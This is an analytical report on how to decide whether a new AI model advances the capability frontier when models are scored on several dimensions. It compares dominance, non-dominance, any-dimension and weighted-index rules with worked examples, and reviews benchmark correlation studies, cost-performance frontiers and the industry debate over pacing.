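# How to define an advance of the AI capability frontier when capabilities have many dimensions

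## What is the capability frontier, and why does it matter who advances it?

The capability frontier of artificial intelligence (AI) is the most that existing AI models can do at a given time. A model advances the frontier if it can do more than the models that came before it. This is fairly easy to judge for a single kind of task, where a model only has to beat the previous best result. But developers test their models on many kinds of tasks, such as programming, mathematics and operating a computer, and the model that leads on one can trail on another. It is then no longer obvious what doing "more" means, so people who agree on every test result can still disagree about whether the frontier moved.

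### Models, capabilities and benchmarks

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a written question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers train the model instead of writing most of its rules by hand. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from a very large amount of text, images and other data. Developers then refine it in post-training, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to mathematics problems. This report is about general-purpose models, so the same model can draft a letter, repair software and answer a question about chemistry.

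The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey with contributions from over 100 experts, distinguishes a model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. The distinction matters in comparisons because better surrounding software can get better results from the same model.

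A capability is a task that a model can perform, together with how well it performs it. Bengio and colleagues rightly add "in specific conditions" to their definition. They reproduce an experiment in which one model's results in mathematics and science improved substantially as the researchers let it use more computing power on each answer. We can therefore say how good a model is at mathematics only after specifying how much computation and which tools it may use.

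A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. A programming benchmark might consist of a few hundred bugs from real software projects, and a model's score would be the share it fixes. A capability category (also called a dimension) is a broader kind of task, such as coding or mathematics, on which people score models separately. People use benchmarks to measure how capable models are in a category, but the measurements are imprecise. Two coding benchmarks can rank the same pair of models differently. A model may also have seen the benchmark's questions during training, which researchers call data contamination, and then part of a high score comes from memory. Bengio and colleagues note that the field has no widely accepted taxonomy of capabilities, so anyone comparing models has to choose a list of categories and could have chosen a different one.

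### What people mean by "frontier"

One common definition, from the British government, covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) adopts this wording. The safety commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul use nearly the same words, according to *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026).

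The phrase is precise only if readers agree on which models are the most advanced, and people dispute that when models have different strengths. It also doesn't specify whether a newcomer has to match those models in every area or only in one. The definition in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes models at the frontier "in general-purpose or specialized domains", so a model that excelled only in biology would seem to qualify.

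A model can also be at the frontier without advancing it. "Match or exceed" covers a model that only equals the best, so a company could release such models for years, correctly call them frontier models, and never advance the frontier.

Some definitions of the frontier don't compare models with each other. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) reserves the term for models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose a severe threat to public safety. California's Senate Bill 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 operations of training computation, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). A model can cross such a threshold after ten others already have. Regulators can use these definitions to decide which models to watch, but not to determine whether a new model advanced the frontier by going further than earlier ones.

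### One scale or several

Comparing competitors is easy on a single scale. Of any two high-jumpers, either one jumped higher or they tied, and if Ana jumped higher than Bea and Bea higher than Cleo, then Ana jumped higher than Cleo. Mathematicians call a ranking with these two properties a complete ordering. If the number of competitors is finite, someone always ranks first, perhaps jointly.

Scores on a single benchmark order models in this way. So does pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text right after pre-training, with lower values being better. Every model has a pretraining loss, so any two models can be compared. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a proposal to set common limits for AI companies based partly on this number. But Kaplan points out that it does not depend on the later stage of training, in which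 models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. Ordering models by pretraining loss therefore leaves out what they learn in that stage.

Suppose one model, Alder, writes better code than another, Birch, but Birch is better at mathematics. Without a decision about how to weigh coding against mathematics, the two models are unranked. This is different from a tie, because a small improvement to one of two tied models would put it ahead. Suppose a third model, Cedar, is slightly better than Alder at both skills. If Alder and Birch were tied, Cedar would be more capable than Birch. But Cedar may still be well behind Birch in mathematics, and then Cedar and Birch are unranked for the same reason Alder and Birch are.

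A partial ordering ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Here Cedar ranks above Alder, and Birch ranks neither above nor below either of them. Such an ordering can have several members with nothing ranked above them. Cedar and Birch are both in that position, so neither is "the most capable model," just as neither a sprinter nor a weightlifter is "the best athlete."

One can always force a complete ordering, as the decathlon does by using a scoring table to convert results in ten events into points and adding them up. But somebody had to decide how many points a metre in the javelin is worth, and a different table could produce a different champion from the same performances.

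Whether real models behave like Alder and Birch has to be measured. If one model were nearly always best at everything, the partial ordering would be complete for practical purposes and the puzzle wouldn't matter. Bengio and colleagues describe performance as "jagged". In early 2026, leading systems answered expert-level questions in mathematics and science but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. They conclude that a single metric captures general-purpose AI poorly. This is evidence that each model's abilities are uneven, which is slightly different from evidence that the ranking of models changes between tasks. If every model were good at algebra and bad at counting objects, all of them would be jagged, but their ranking might still be the same on both tasks.

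### What to settle before comparing

Even if everyone agreed on the categories and on how to weigh them, a claim about advancing the frontier would be incomplete, because any one of four other choices can reverse it.

The reference set is the group of existing models against which someone compares a new one. It might contain every model in the world, only competitors' models, only models whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, or only the developer's own earlier models. A model can be the best of the downloadable ones but far from the best overall. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stated that its Claude Opus 4.7 did not advance the capability frontier, on the grounds that its earlier Claude Mythos Preview scored higher. That comparison used a single index and only the company's own models, so competitors' models could not have changed the result.

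AI companies use models internally, sometimes for months, before customers see them, and some models never go on sale. If these unreleased models count towards the frontier, a release that looks like a large advance may not be one, because a rival already had a stronger model in-house. Outsiders can seldom check. Bengio and colleagues list systems that companies deploy only internally among the things the public and policymakers know least about, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the same lack of visibility. Excluding unreleased models makes the comparison checkable, but it also means a company could build a model far more capable than all others and use it for its own research without advancing the frontier under this definition.

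Releases are the thing to track if the concern is what customers or criminals can get hold of, but concern about what a model might do inside the company that built it requires tracking development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* tracks development, defining pacing by when AIs above a specified level of capability come into existence, whether or not anyone sells them.

The date of comparison matters for the same reason. Suppose Cedar finishes training in March, when it beats every existing model at everything, but its developer doesn't release it until July. In May, a rival finishes and releases Dogwood, which beats Cedar at everything. Cedar advanced the frontier if we compare models as of the end of its training, but not if we compare them as of its release. Someone could give either answer without being wrong about what any of the models can do. Developers also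 update their models and add better tools after launch, so a new model that beats a rival's published launch scores may lose to the rival's current version.

The last choice is how large a lead must be to count as an advance. People usually talk about "meaningfully" or "substantially" advancing the frontier, and much of their argument depends on what the adverb means. Setting a threshold is difficult partly because test scores are noisy. A model can score a little differently when someone reruns the same test or rewords the instructions, so a very small lead may not be real. Repeated testing makes this part of the problem manageable by showing how large the noise is.

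Defining a large lead is harder. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no interval scale, meaning no unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature. A benchmark score counts completed tasks, and the tasks that separate two low-scoring models may be much easier than those that separate two high-scoring ones, so equal gaps in score need not be equal gaps in ability. If Lewis is right, subtracting one score from another can't establish whether a model was a big leap or a small increment. His objection applies much less to claims about order, because scores on a given benchmark can still show which model is ahead. But a developer that promises not to advance the frontier *meaningfully* has made a promise about size, which is harder to check than one about order.

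### Why anyone minds

Much of the interest in who leads is commercial, and a vague word does less harm in an advertisement than in a promise. Many people understood Anthropic to have promised not to push the frontier. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, critics objected that the model was clearly better than OpenAI's GPT-4 "in some ways", as *Anthropic AI made the right call* summarizes their complaint. Whether being better in some ways is enough to break such a promise is the same question as in the case of Alder and Birch.

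In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to improve its models more slowly (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably, and observes that Anthropic was winning the race when it made the appeal.

Anthropic's position is awkward by its chief executive's own account. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei describes a strategy he calls the Race to the Top, in which a company shows that a responsible practice is workable and market-like pressure then pushes competitors to copy it. His main example is hiring. He asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers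 and the press can sometimes have a similar effect. The strategy works better for the company in the lead because it has more influence on the others, but Amodei writes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts the description but rejects the bargain, arguing that a leader of this kind induces others to copy its safety practices and also to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He thinks the practices at Anthropic's "top" are still badly inadequate, so he values the copying of them less than Amodei does. He also points to a footnote in which Amodei grants that a company can run the Race to the Top without leading.

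It is hard to tell how much the footnote concedes. The phrase "to some extent" suggests that the strategy loses much of its force when a company is behind, but "not quite as powerfully" suggests that it loses little. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting, which shows that the pull exists but not how it changes with a company's rank. If a company in second place keeps most of the pull, then leading adds little except a faster race. If it keeps only a fraction, the company has to weigh more pull against a faster race, and to do that well it has to know whether its next model would put it ahead.

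## What are the candidate rules, and when do they disagree?

Four rules cover most of what people mean when they say a new model advances the frontier. All four start from the same table of test scores but don't always give the same answer.

Suppose people score models in coding, maths and computer use, where higher scores are better. Models A and B already exist and make up the reference set. A developer has just finished a third model, N.

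| Model | Coding | Maths | Computer use | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 80 | 50 | 66.7 | 66.0 |
| B | 60 | 90 | 40 | 63.3 | 60.0 |
| N | 72 | 70 | 55 | 65.7 | 66.5 |

### Four rules

Let $R$ be the reference set, $n_k$ the new model's score in category $k$, and $r_k$ the score of an existing model $r$ in the same category.

Under the any-dimension rule, a new model advances the frontier if it beats every model in the reference set in at least one category. That is, there is some $k$ with $n_k > r_k$ for every $r$ in $R$. The category must be the same for all reference models, so beating A only in maths and B only in coding isn't enough. N qualifies in two categories, because its scores of 72 in coding and 55 in computer use are the highest in the table.

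The dominance rule is usually much stricter. One model dominates another if it is at least as good in every category ($n_k \ge r_k$ for all $k$) and better in at least one ($n_k > r_k$ for some $k$). The rule requires the new model to dominate every model in $R$, so it must at least match the best existing score in every category, here 70, 90 and 50. N has the lowest maths score of the three models, so it dominates neither rival.

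Under the non-dominance rule, a new model advances the frontier if no model in $R$ dominates it. N passes because a model would need to score at least 72 in coding to dominate it, and neither rival does. The non-dominated members of a group form its Pareto frontier, which here includes A, B and N. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) proves that every finite group has a Pareto frontier. If every model were dominated by another, you could keep moving to a better model forever, which is impossible in a finite group.

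For the index rule, somebody first has to fix a weight $w_k$ for each category, by judgement or by statistical estimation. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. A model's index is its weighted average,

$$I_w(n) = \sum_k w_k n_k,$$

and the new model advances the frontier if $I_w(n) > I_w(r)$ for every $r$ in $R$. With equal weights, N loses to A by one point. With weights of 0.5 for coding, 0.2 for maths and 0.3 for computer use, N wins by half a point.

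So N advances the frontier under the any-dimension and non-dominance rules but not under the dominance rule. Under the index rule, the result depends on the weights.

### How far the weights decide the winner

N beats A by 2 points in coding and by 5 in computer use, and it trails by 10 in maths. Its index is therefore higher than A's exactly when

$$2w_{\text{coding}} + 5w_{\text{computer use}} > 10w_{\text{maths}}.$$

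If coding and computer use get equal weight, N leads when maths weighs less than 7/27 (about 26%), A leads from there up to 50%, and B leads above that. Each of the three models comes first under some weighting that a sensible person could defend. The 26% threshold falls to 17% if all the remaining weight goes to coding, where N's lead is small, and rises to 33% if it all goes to computer use.

Averaging the columns gives maths a weight of 33%, which is enough to keep N behind. Equal weights are as much a choice as any other set of weights, though people who average may not notice they are making it.

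The index rule's result also depends on the spacing of the scores, so it is the only one of the four rules open to Lewis's objection that equal gaps in a benchmark score need not be equal gaps in ability. If the maths benchmark were replaced with another on which B still scored 90 but A scored 74 and N scored 72, the maths ranking would not change. But with equal weights, N would now average 66.3 and A only 64.7, so N would take the lead. The other three rules would give the same answers as before, because they depend only on the order of the scores within each category.

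### What follows from what

The rules are related, and a few short proofs show how.

Suppose N dominates A. If every weight is positive, the difference between their indexes, $\sum_k w_k(n_k - a_k)$, has at least one positive term and no negative ones. So a model that dominates all its rivals leads the index under every all-positive weighting. Conversely, a model that leads under every all-positive weighting can't trail any rival in any category, because it would lose under a weighting that put nearly all the weight on that category. The dominance rule is therefore equivalent to requiring a model to lead the index under every all-positive weighting.

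If a new model has a strict lead in one category, some weighting of the categories puts it first on the index. Let $g$ be its smallest lead in that category and $L$ its largest deficit to any rival in any other category. The new model comes first if the winning category's weight exceeds $L/(g+L)$, because its gain there is then bigger than anything it can lose elsewhere. In the example, N's largest deficit is 20 points, to B in maths. N leads computer use by at least 5 points, so any weight above 80% on that category is enough. For coding, where N leads A by only 2 points, the figure is 91%. Smaller weights may also be enough, but the proof shows only that a suitable weighting exists, and it may be one that nobody would propose.

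A strict index lead under some weighting implies non-dominance. If A dominated N, A would score at least as high in every category, so no set of non-negative weights could put N strictly ahead. The lead must be strict because, if some weights are zero, two options can tie for first even though one dominates the other. Engineers often state a weaker result. In *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), for example, a winner on a weighted sum is only "weakly efficient", meaning that nothing beats it on every criterion at once.

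A model can lead an index without leading in any category. Suppose two specialist models score (100, 0) and (0, 100) in two categories, and a new model scores (60, 60). With equal weights, the new model's index score is 60 and each specialist's is 50, although the new model is 40 points behind the best score in each category.

An undominated model may also trail on the index under every weighting. Suppose a new model, C, scores 64 in coding, 84 in maths and 44 in computer use. Neither A nor B dominates C, because C is better than A at maths and better than B at coding and computer use. But A and B average 65 in coding, 85 in maths and 45 in computer use, so C is one point below their average in every category. Whatever the weights, C's index is therefore one point below the average of A's and B's, and at least one point below the higher of the two.

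*ParetoChat* (2026) calls points like C *unsupported*. Optimisation researchers have known for decades that weighted sums miss such points; *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) traces the result to papers from 1985 and 1997. The problem disappears if the available options form a convex shape (roughly, one without dents), as they may when an engineer can vary a design continuously. AI models are a short list of separate points, so there is no reason to expect them to form such a shape.

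In the last counterexample, a model with scores of (1, 1) dominates both (1, 0) and (0, 1) but only ties for first place in each category. It therefore passes the dominance rule and fails the any-dimension rule, even though the any-dimension rule seems much easier to pass. This can't happen without ties, because a model that dominates every rival is then strictly ahead of all of them in every category.

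When the new model has only one rival, the any-dimension and non-dominance rules agree unless the two models have identical scores. If their scores differ and the rival doesn't dominate the new model, the new model must be ahead on at least one dimension. People who argue over a single pair of models, as many did with Claude 3 and GPT-4, can therefore easily miss that they are using different rules.

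### Ties and noise

Ties become common once only differences larger than the noise count, even though exact ties look rare when scores have a decimal place. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) measured the run time, energy use and peak memory of correct programs written by 13 models in seven programming languages. Under its definition, one model dominates another if it is significantly better on at least one of these measures and significantly worse on none. Differences that are not significant count as ties.

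OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the clear winner of the contest and the only model that no other model significantly beat on any measure. On 99 problems from the programming-practice site LeetCode, it dominated 11 of its 12 rivals, and on a set of ten heavier programs it dominated 10. It still fails the dominance rule on both sets, because at least one rival on each set tied with it on all three measures. If leads have to be significant, it also fails the any-dimension rule, so non-dominance is the only one of the three rules that need no weights that it passes.

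Requiring statistical significance can also keep a weak model non-dominated, because a model that fails often enough leaves little to measure. GLM-5.3-Flash solved only 22 of the 70 tasks in the heavier set (ten programs in seven languages), but it still shares the top level with GPT-6 Astra because 22 programs were too few for the tests to separate the two.

Rua and colleagues write that a dominated model is "inferior under any weighting of the metrics". This follows from the first proof above if statistical ties are treated as real ties and all the weights are positive, but it isn't quite true of the raw figures. GPT-6 Astra dominates Claude Fable 5.1 on the LeetCode problems, but Fable won 51% of its memory comparisons and Astra won 50%. An index with nearly all its weight on memory would therefore put Fable ahead of Astra. The one-point gap is probably noise, so the problem is more with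 the wording than with the ranking.

Ignoring insignificant differences can also make dominance intransitive, which can't happen with exact scores. Suppose X uses slightly more memory than Y, and Y slightly more than Z, with each gap too small to be significant. The two gaps together may be significant. If so, and if X also writes faster programs than Y, and Y faster ones than Z, then X dominates Y and Y dominates Z, but X doesn't dominate Z.

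### Arguments for and against

One can think of the frontier as the best score that any existing model achieves on each dimension. A user who can switch models will use A for coding and B for maths, and so already has scores of 70, 90 and 50 available. N raises these to 72, 90 and 55, while C raises none of them. The any-dimension rule counts a model as an advance exactly when it raises at least one of these best scores, which is a good reason to take the rule seriously, particularly if the concern is one dangerous ability.

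But under the any-dimension rule, a lead of a tenth of a point in one category is enough to pass, and finer categories create more chances to pass. The rule can also miss useful balanced models. Some jobs need two skills at once, like turning a physics problem into a working simulation, and a user can't always split them between a math specialist and a programming specialist. The two specialists with scores of (100, 0) and (0, 100) might both fail at such a job, and the newcomer with (60, 60) might be the first model that can do it, but the rule wouldn't count the newcomer as an advance.

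The non-dominance rule handles balanced models better. If a customer needs at least 64 in coding, 84 in maths and 44 in computer use, A fails on maths and B fails on coding, so C is the only model they can use, even though no weighting ranks it first. Every non-dominated model without an exact duplicate is likewise the only choice for some conceivable customer, because no other existing model meets minimum requirements equal to its scores. Rua and colleagues chose the Pareto frontier for a similar reason, since some developers need fast programs and others need ones that use little energy or memory, and a single composite score would favour some developers over others.

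The non-dominated standard is easy to meet. Even an exact copy of A meets it, so anyone using this rule to define advances should at least exclude copies. The rule also tends to admit more models as the number of categories grows. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) analysed votes from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers and pick the better one. With five categories, 3 of 35 models were on the frontier. Among models with web search, compared across nine categories of search, 5 of 8 were.

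That contrast is suggestive but weaker than it looks. A third dataset, on images, had eight categories, but only 3 of its 12 models were on the frontier. The search data also had only about 120 votes behind each model's score in a category, compared with about 840 in the five-category data. Random error alone can put a model ahead of a rival in some category and so keep it on the frontier. Shan and colleagues also use a more generous definition than the usual one, removing a model only if another is strictly better in every category. They reason that someone who cares about just one category has no reason to discard either of two models that tie in it. Under this definition, (1, 1) doesn't dominate (1, 0), so the frontier is always at least as large as under the usual one.

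The great advantage of dominance is that nobody who accepts the categories and scores can dispute the result by proposing other weights. Its weakness is that it can reject large improvements. A model that scored 95 in coding, 89 in maths and 95 in computer use would be far better than A and B overall, but it would fail the rule because B has 90 in maths. The problem gets worse as the reference set grows, because a single narrow system that excels at one thing can stop every general-purpose model from passing.

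This makes dominance a poor test of whether a model has advanced the frontier in any ordinary sense. It works better as a sufficient condition, since a model that dominates every earlier one has clearly advanced the frontier.

The main attraction of the index rule is that it nearly always gives an answer, and it counts the leap to (95, 89, 95) as an advance under any reasonable weighting. But using it means accepting the weights, the spacing of the scores, and compensation between categories. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) calls a weighted sum "fully compensatory", meaning that a gain on one criterion can make up for a loss on any other. With equal weights, four more points in computer use would put N ahead of A without any improvement in N's poor maths. That may be fine for someone choosing an office assistant. It is harder to accept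 if one of the categories is the ability to find security holes, because mediocre results elsewhere could hide a large advance in a dangerous skill.

Exceptional results on a handful of tasks can also determine the whole ranking, which *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) lists among the standard complaints about averaging benchmark scores. In an equal-weighted average, a category whose scores range from 0 to 100 will count for more than one whose scores range from 80 to 85, so the effective weights can be far from the nominal ones.

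Replacing the many dimensions with one measurement, such as pretraining loss, still weights them implicitly, since differences that don't affect the loss get a weight of zero. Kaplan values loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, and it can do that very well without being a good summary of the finished model.

Another option is to leave some pairs unranked. Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, compared three algorithms for training neural networks on eight problems, looking at both how well and how quickly each one worked. When one algorithm was better on one criterion and worse on the other, they recorded the pair as incomparable. They argue that forcing the algorithms into a single order would hide this incomparability. The position is sound, but a company deciding whether it has kept a promise needs a yes-or-no answer, which this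 approach doesn't give when the result is "incomparable".

### When people half agree about the weights

Few people think that maths should get exactly 20% of the weight. Many more would accept that it should get somewhere between 10% and 20%. This suggests an intermediate rule: agree on a range of weightings, and say that a model advances the frontier if it leads under every weighting in the range. In symbols, if $W$ is the agreed set of weightings, the rule requires

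$$I_w(n) > I_w(r) \quad \text{for every } w \text{ in } W \text{ and every } r \text{ in } R.$$

This rule is the same as the index rule when $W$ contains a single weighting and, by the first proof above, the same as the dominance rule when $W$ contains every all-positive weighting. Other choices of $W$ give rules between these two, and a wider range of weightings makes the test harder to pass.

The rule is easy to check because, when upper and lower limits on the weights define the range, the difference between two indexes is always smallest at a corner of the range, so only the corners matter. Say the parties agree to give coding between 40% and 60% of the weight, maths between 10% and 20%, and computer use the rest. N's lead over A is smallest, at 0.2 points, when coding has 60% and maths has 20%, so N narrowly advances the frontier. If the upper limit for maths had been 25%, N would have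 lost to A by about half a point with coding at 60% and maths at 25%, and failed the test.

When the range of allowed weights is very broad, often no model leads throughout it. If each category can have anywhere from 20% to 60% of the weight, N leads at one extreme and B at another, so people have to agree on the weights before they can agree on which model is ahead. The leap to (95, 89, 95), however, passes easily. With equal weight on coding and computer use, it leads until maths has about 98% of the weight.

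The compromise still depends on the spacing of the scores, and it still lets gains in one category offset losses in another. Someone who wants a particular model to fail can also insist on a wider range, much as they could have insisted on a different weight. But arguing over a range seems easier than arguing over a single weight, and a developer has little room to cheat if it names the range before it knows the new model's scores. Among rules that combine scores across categories, this looks like the best default.

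### Do cost and speed belong among the categories?

Every category so far has been something a model can do, but many charts labeled "Pareto frontier" have price on one axis. According to *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), researchers typically judge language models by plotting error rate against cost and looking for the non-dominated ones. The business press also uses the phrase. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, applies it to developers' competition over cost and intelligence, and Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, describes AI companies as moving from competing to have the best model to competing on cost.

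Low price can mathematically be treated as one more score, but including it makes three of the rules too easy for bad models to pass and the fourth nearly impossible for good ones. Suppose the example also includes a model D that scores 20, 15 and 5 and costs a hundredth as much as the others. No model dominates D, because no other model is as cheap. D also has a strict lead on price, so it passes the any-dimension rule and leads the index under some weighting. To pass the dominance rule, a new model would have to be as cheap as D and match the best scores of A and B.

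Adding a category can remove a model from the Pareto frontier only if the model ties with a rival in every existing category and the rival does better in the new one. If the model is ahead of the rival in any category, it keeps that lead however many categories are added. In the contest that Rua and colleagues ran, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 tied with GPT-6 Astra on run time and energy on the ten heavier programs, and dropped off the top level only because of peak memory.

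Real charts contain plenty of models like D. The software company Village estimates a capability score and a cost per task for many models and settings. Its *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) shows 21 points on the frontier at the end of October 2026. One of them is Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024 that is not cutting-edge. *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) covers models meant for modest hardware. One of these was never the best at the tasks, but it was in every non-dominated set because it used the least time, memory and energy in all fifteen test conditions.

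Counting points on such a frontier can also mislead. Models with downloadable weights held 5 of Village's 21 points, almost a quarter. But when Village looked for the most capable model at each budget from 1% to three times the cost of GPT-5, a downloadable model won at only 3% of budgets. Widening the range to between 0.3% and ten times GPT-5's cost raised that to 16%, because tiny models win at the cheapest end. The website *Best value LLM* deals with this by hiding models below a minimum score, so that an old, tiny model doesn't set the start of the line just because it is very cheap. This is a sensible fix, but it implies that non-dominance alone doesn't make a model interesting.

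There is a good case for counting cost. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold per year since 2023. A model that matches last year's best performance at a thirteenth of the price raises no top score, but it can make that performance affordable to many more people. Lower cost can also increase capability more directly. For the same money, a user can run the cheaper model on a problem thirteen times, and where a computer can check the answers, only one attempt has to succeed.

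Price can be treated as a condition of the test instead of a category. If every model gets the same budget per task, any advantage a cheaper model has will appear as a higher score. Speed can work the same way, with a deadline after which an answer counts as wrong. The four rules then apply to capability scores alone, and D gets no credit for a low price if it fails the tasks. Somebody has to choose the budget, but that is easier to discuss than how many maths points a cent is worth. Different budgets can produce different leaders, so a careful comparison would report results for several.

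The run times in *PerfArena* measure how fast the finished programs run, not how fast the model writes them. A model that writes faster programs is better at programming, so run time belongs among the capabilities there. The price of using the model is a separate matter, and a higher price doesn't reliably go with faster programs. On the LeetCode problems, the most expensive model cost 2.6 times as much per correct program as GPT-6 Astra, and on the heavier set 9.3 times as much, without producing faster code. GPT-5.6 Luna was on the bottom level for the heavier set, with programs that took almost three times as long to run as GPT-6 Astra's, but each correct program cost about half a cent, less than any other model's. If price were added as a fourth measure and the raw figures were taken at face value, Luna would move from the bottom level to the Pareto frontier even though its programs would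 be no better.

Cost-performance charts also don't resolve how to compare models across many capabilities. *Best value LLM* uses an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis as its vertical axis, and Village uses its own capability score. Both measures combine coding, maths and other capabilities into one number, so a model on the frontier is non-dominated only on price and that number. It may still be much worse at maths than a cheaper model.

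## Do AI models already fall into a single order of capability?

Combining coding, maths and computer use into one number would do no harm if the same model always came first in all three. If every category ranked the models in the same order, without ties, the top model would dominate all the others and all four rules would agree. Several research groups have measured how close real models come to this, and their results depend heavily on which models they compare.

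### How well benchmark rankings agree

A rank correlation measures how similarly two benchmarks order the same models. It is 1 when the orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated it for every pair among 17 benchmarks, with at least five models in common per pair. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank on one coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a maths benchmark almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding benchmark. Epoch AI gives this agreement as its reason for building the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability scale estimated statistically from many benchmarks.

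Two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73 still often disagree about which of two models is better. If scores follow a bell curve, they put about 23% of all pairs of models in opposite orders. The figure is about 20% at a correlation of 0.79 and about 25% at 0.68.

Disagreement about the order of the top models barely lowers a rank correlation. Suppose two benchmarks rank 50 models identically, except that they swap first and second place. Their rank correlation is still 0.9999. But the two leading models are the ones that matter for the frontier, and neither dominates the other. Which one leads an index depends on how the index weights the benchmarks.

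### One large dimension

With 17 benchmarks there are 136 pairs to compare, so researchers use two methods to summarize them. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. Factor analysis assumes that a few unobserved abilities, plus quirks of each benchmark, produced the scores, and estimates how strongly each benchmark depends on each ability. When one ability accounts for much of the variation across all the benchmarks, researchers call it a general factor.

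The early results were mixed. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models of the GPT-3 generation on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. They concluded that capabilities are "not monolithic". Three factors, which they read as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting text), together explained 82% of the variance, and the largest explained only 33%. They acknowledged that their factor model fitted the data rather poorly, as expected with so few language models. A second method, better suited to small samples, gave similar factors.

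*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 models from 21 families, all pre-trained only. Three components explained about 97% of the variance, and the first alone explained nearly 80%. The gap between 33% and 80% arises partly because Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors to make them easier to interpret, which spreads the shared variance over several factors, while the first principal component is calculated to capture as much variance as possible.

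Studies of newer models also find one large dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied factor analysis to 156 models and 10 benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and a comparison with random data did not support a second. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. For the 96 entries with scores on all 12 benchmarks, the average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first principal component held 79.4% of the variance. Some of those entries are the same model at different effort settings, so there are fewer than 96 independent observations.

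In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures a smaller share of the variance, about half. That analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The variety of the benchmarks, which include video understanding, operating a computer and playing the factory-building game Factorio, may have lowered the share. So may the many missing scores, which Epoch AI filled in from similar cases. Even so, the first component gives every benchmark listed a positive weight of similar size, so it is close to a plain average.

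All of these percentages depend on which tests were chosen. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) argues that a set of benchmarks can reveal a dimension only if some of them probe it and the models differ noticeably on it. For example, Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests borrowed from neuropsychology, and the combined result correlated strongly (0.86) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. But scores on one of the tests, abstract pattern puzzles shown as pictures, were almost unrelated to that average (0.09). This second correlation is rough because it is based on at most ten models. If it is approximately right, adding several such puzzles to a leaderboard would weaken the general factor even if the models stayed the same.

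### What the single dimension leaves out

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis is only borderline distinguishable from noise, but its weights form a recognisable pattern. They are positive for office work and operating a computer, and negative for understanding video, reasoning about images and very hard mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, while the five lowest are all from OpenAI. Those Claude models date from 2024 and 2025, so the profile may not fit Anthropic's current models.

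Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, found something similar in a larger table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. They hid some of the known scores and tried to predict them from the rest. Predictions were best with two dimensions and got worse with more. The first dimension tracks overall strength. On the second, four of the top five models are again Claude models, and competition maths is again at the opposite end. But agentic web search (finding answers through many steps of browsing) is at the maths end here, whereas Epoch AI found agentic tasks on Claude's side. Two of the benchmarks at the maths end are competitions from 2026, and the Claude models at the other end are older than that, so the second dimension may also partly reflect the age of models and tests.

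Zeng and Papailiopoulos can predict a model's other published scores from its scores on five benchmarks, with a median error of 3.93 points. This is useful to anyone paying for evaluations, but much less useful for deciding which model is ahead, because an error of four points can hide or reverse a two-point lead.

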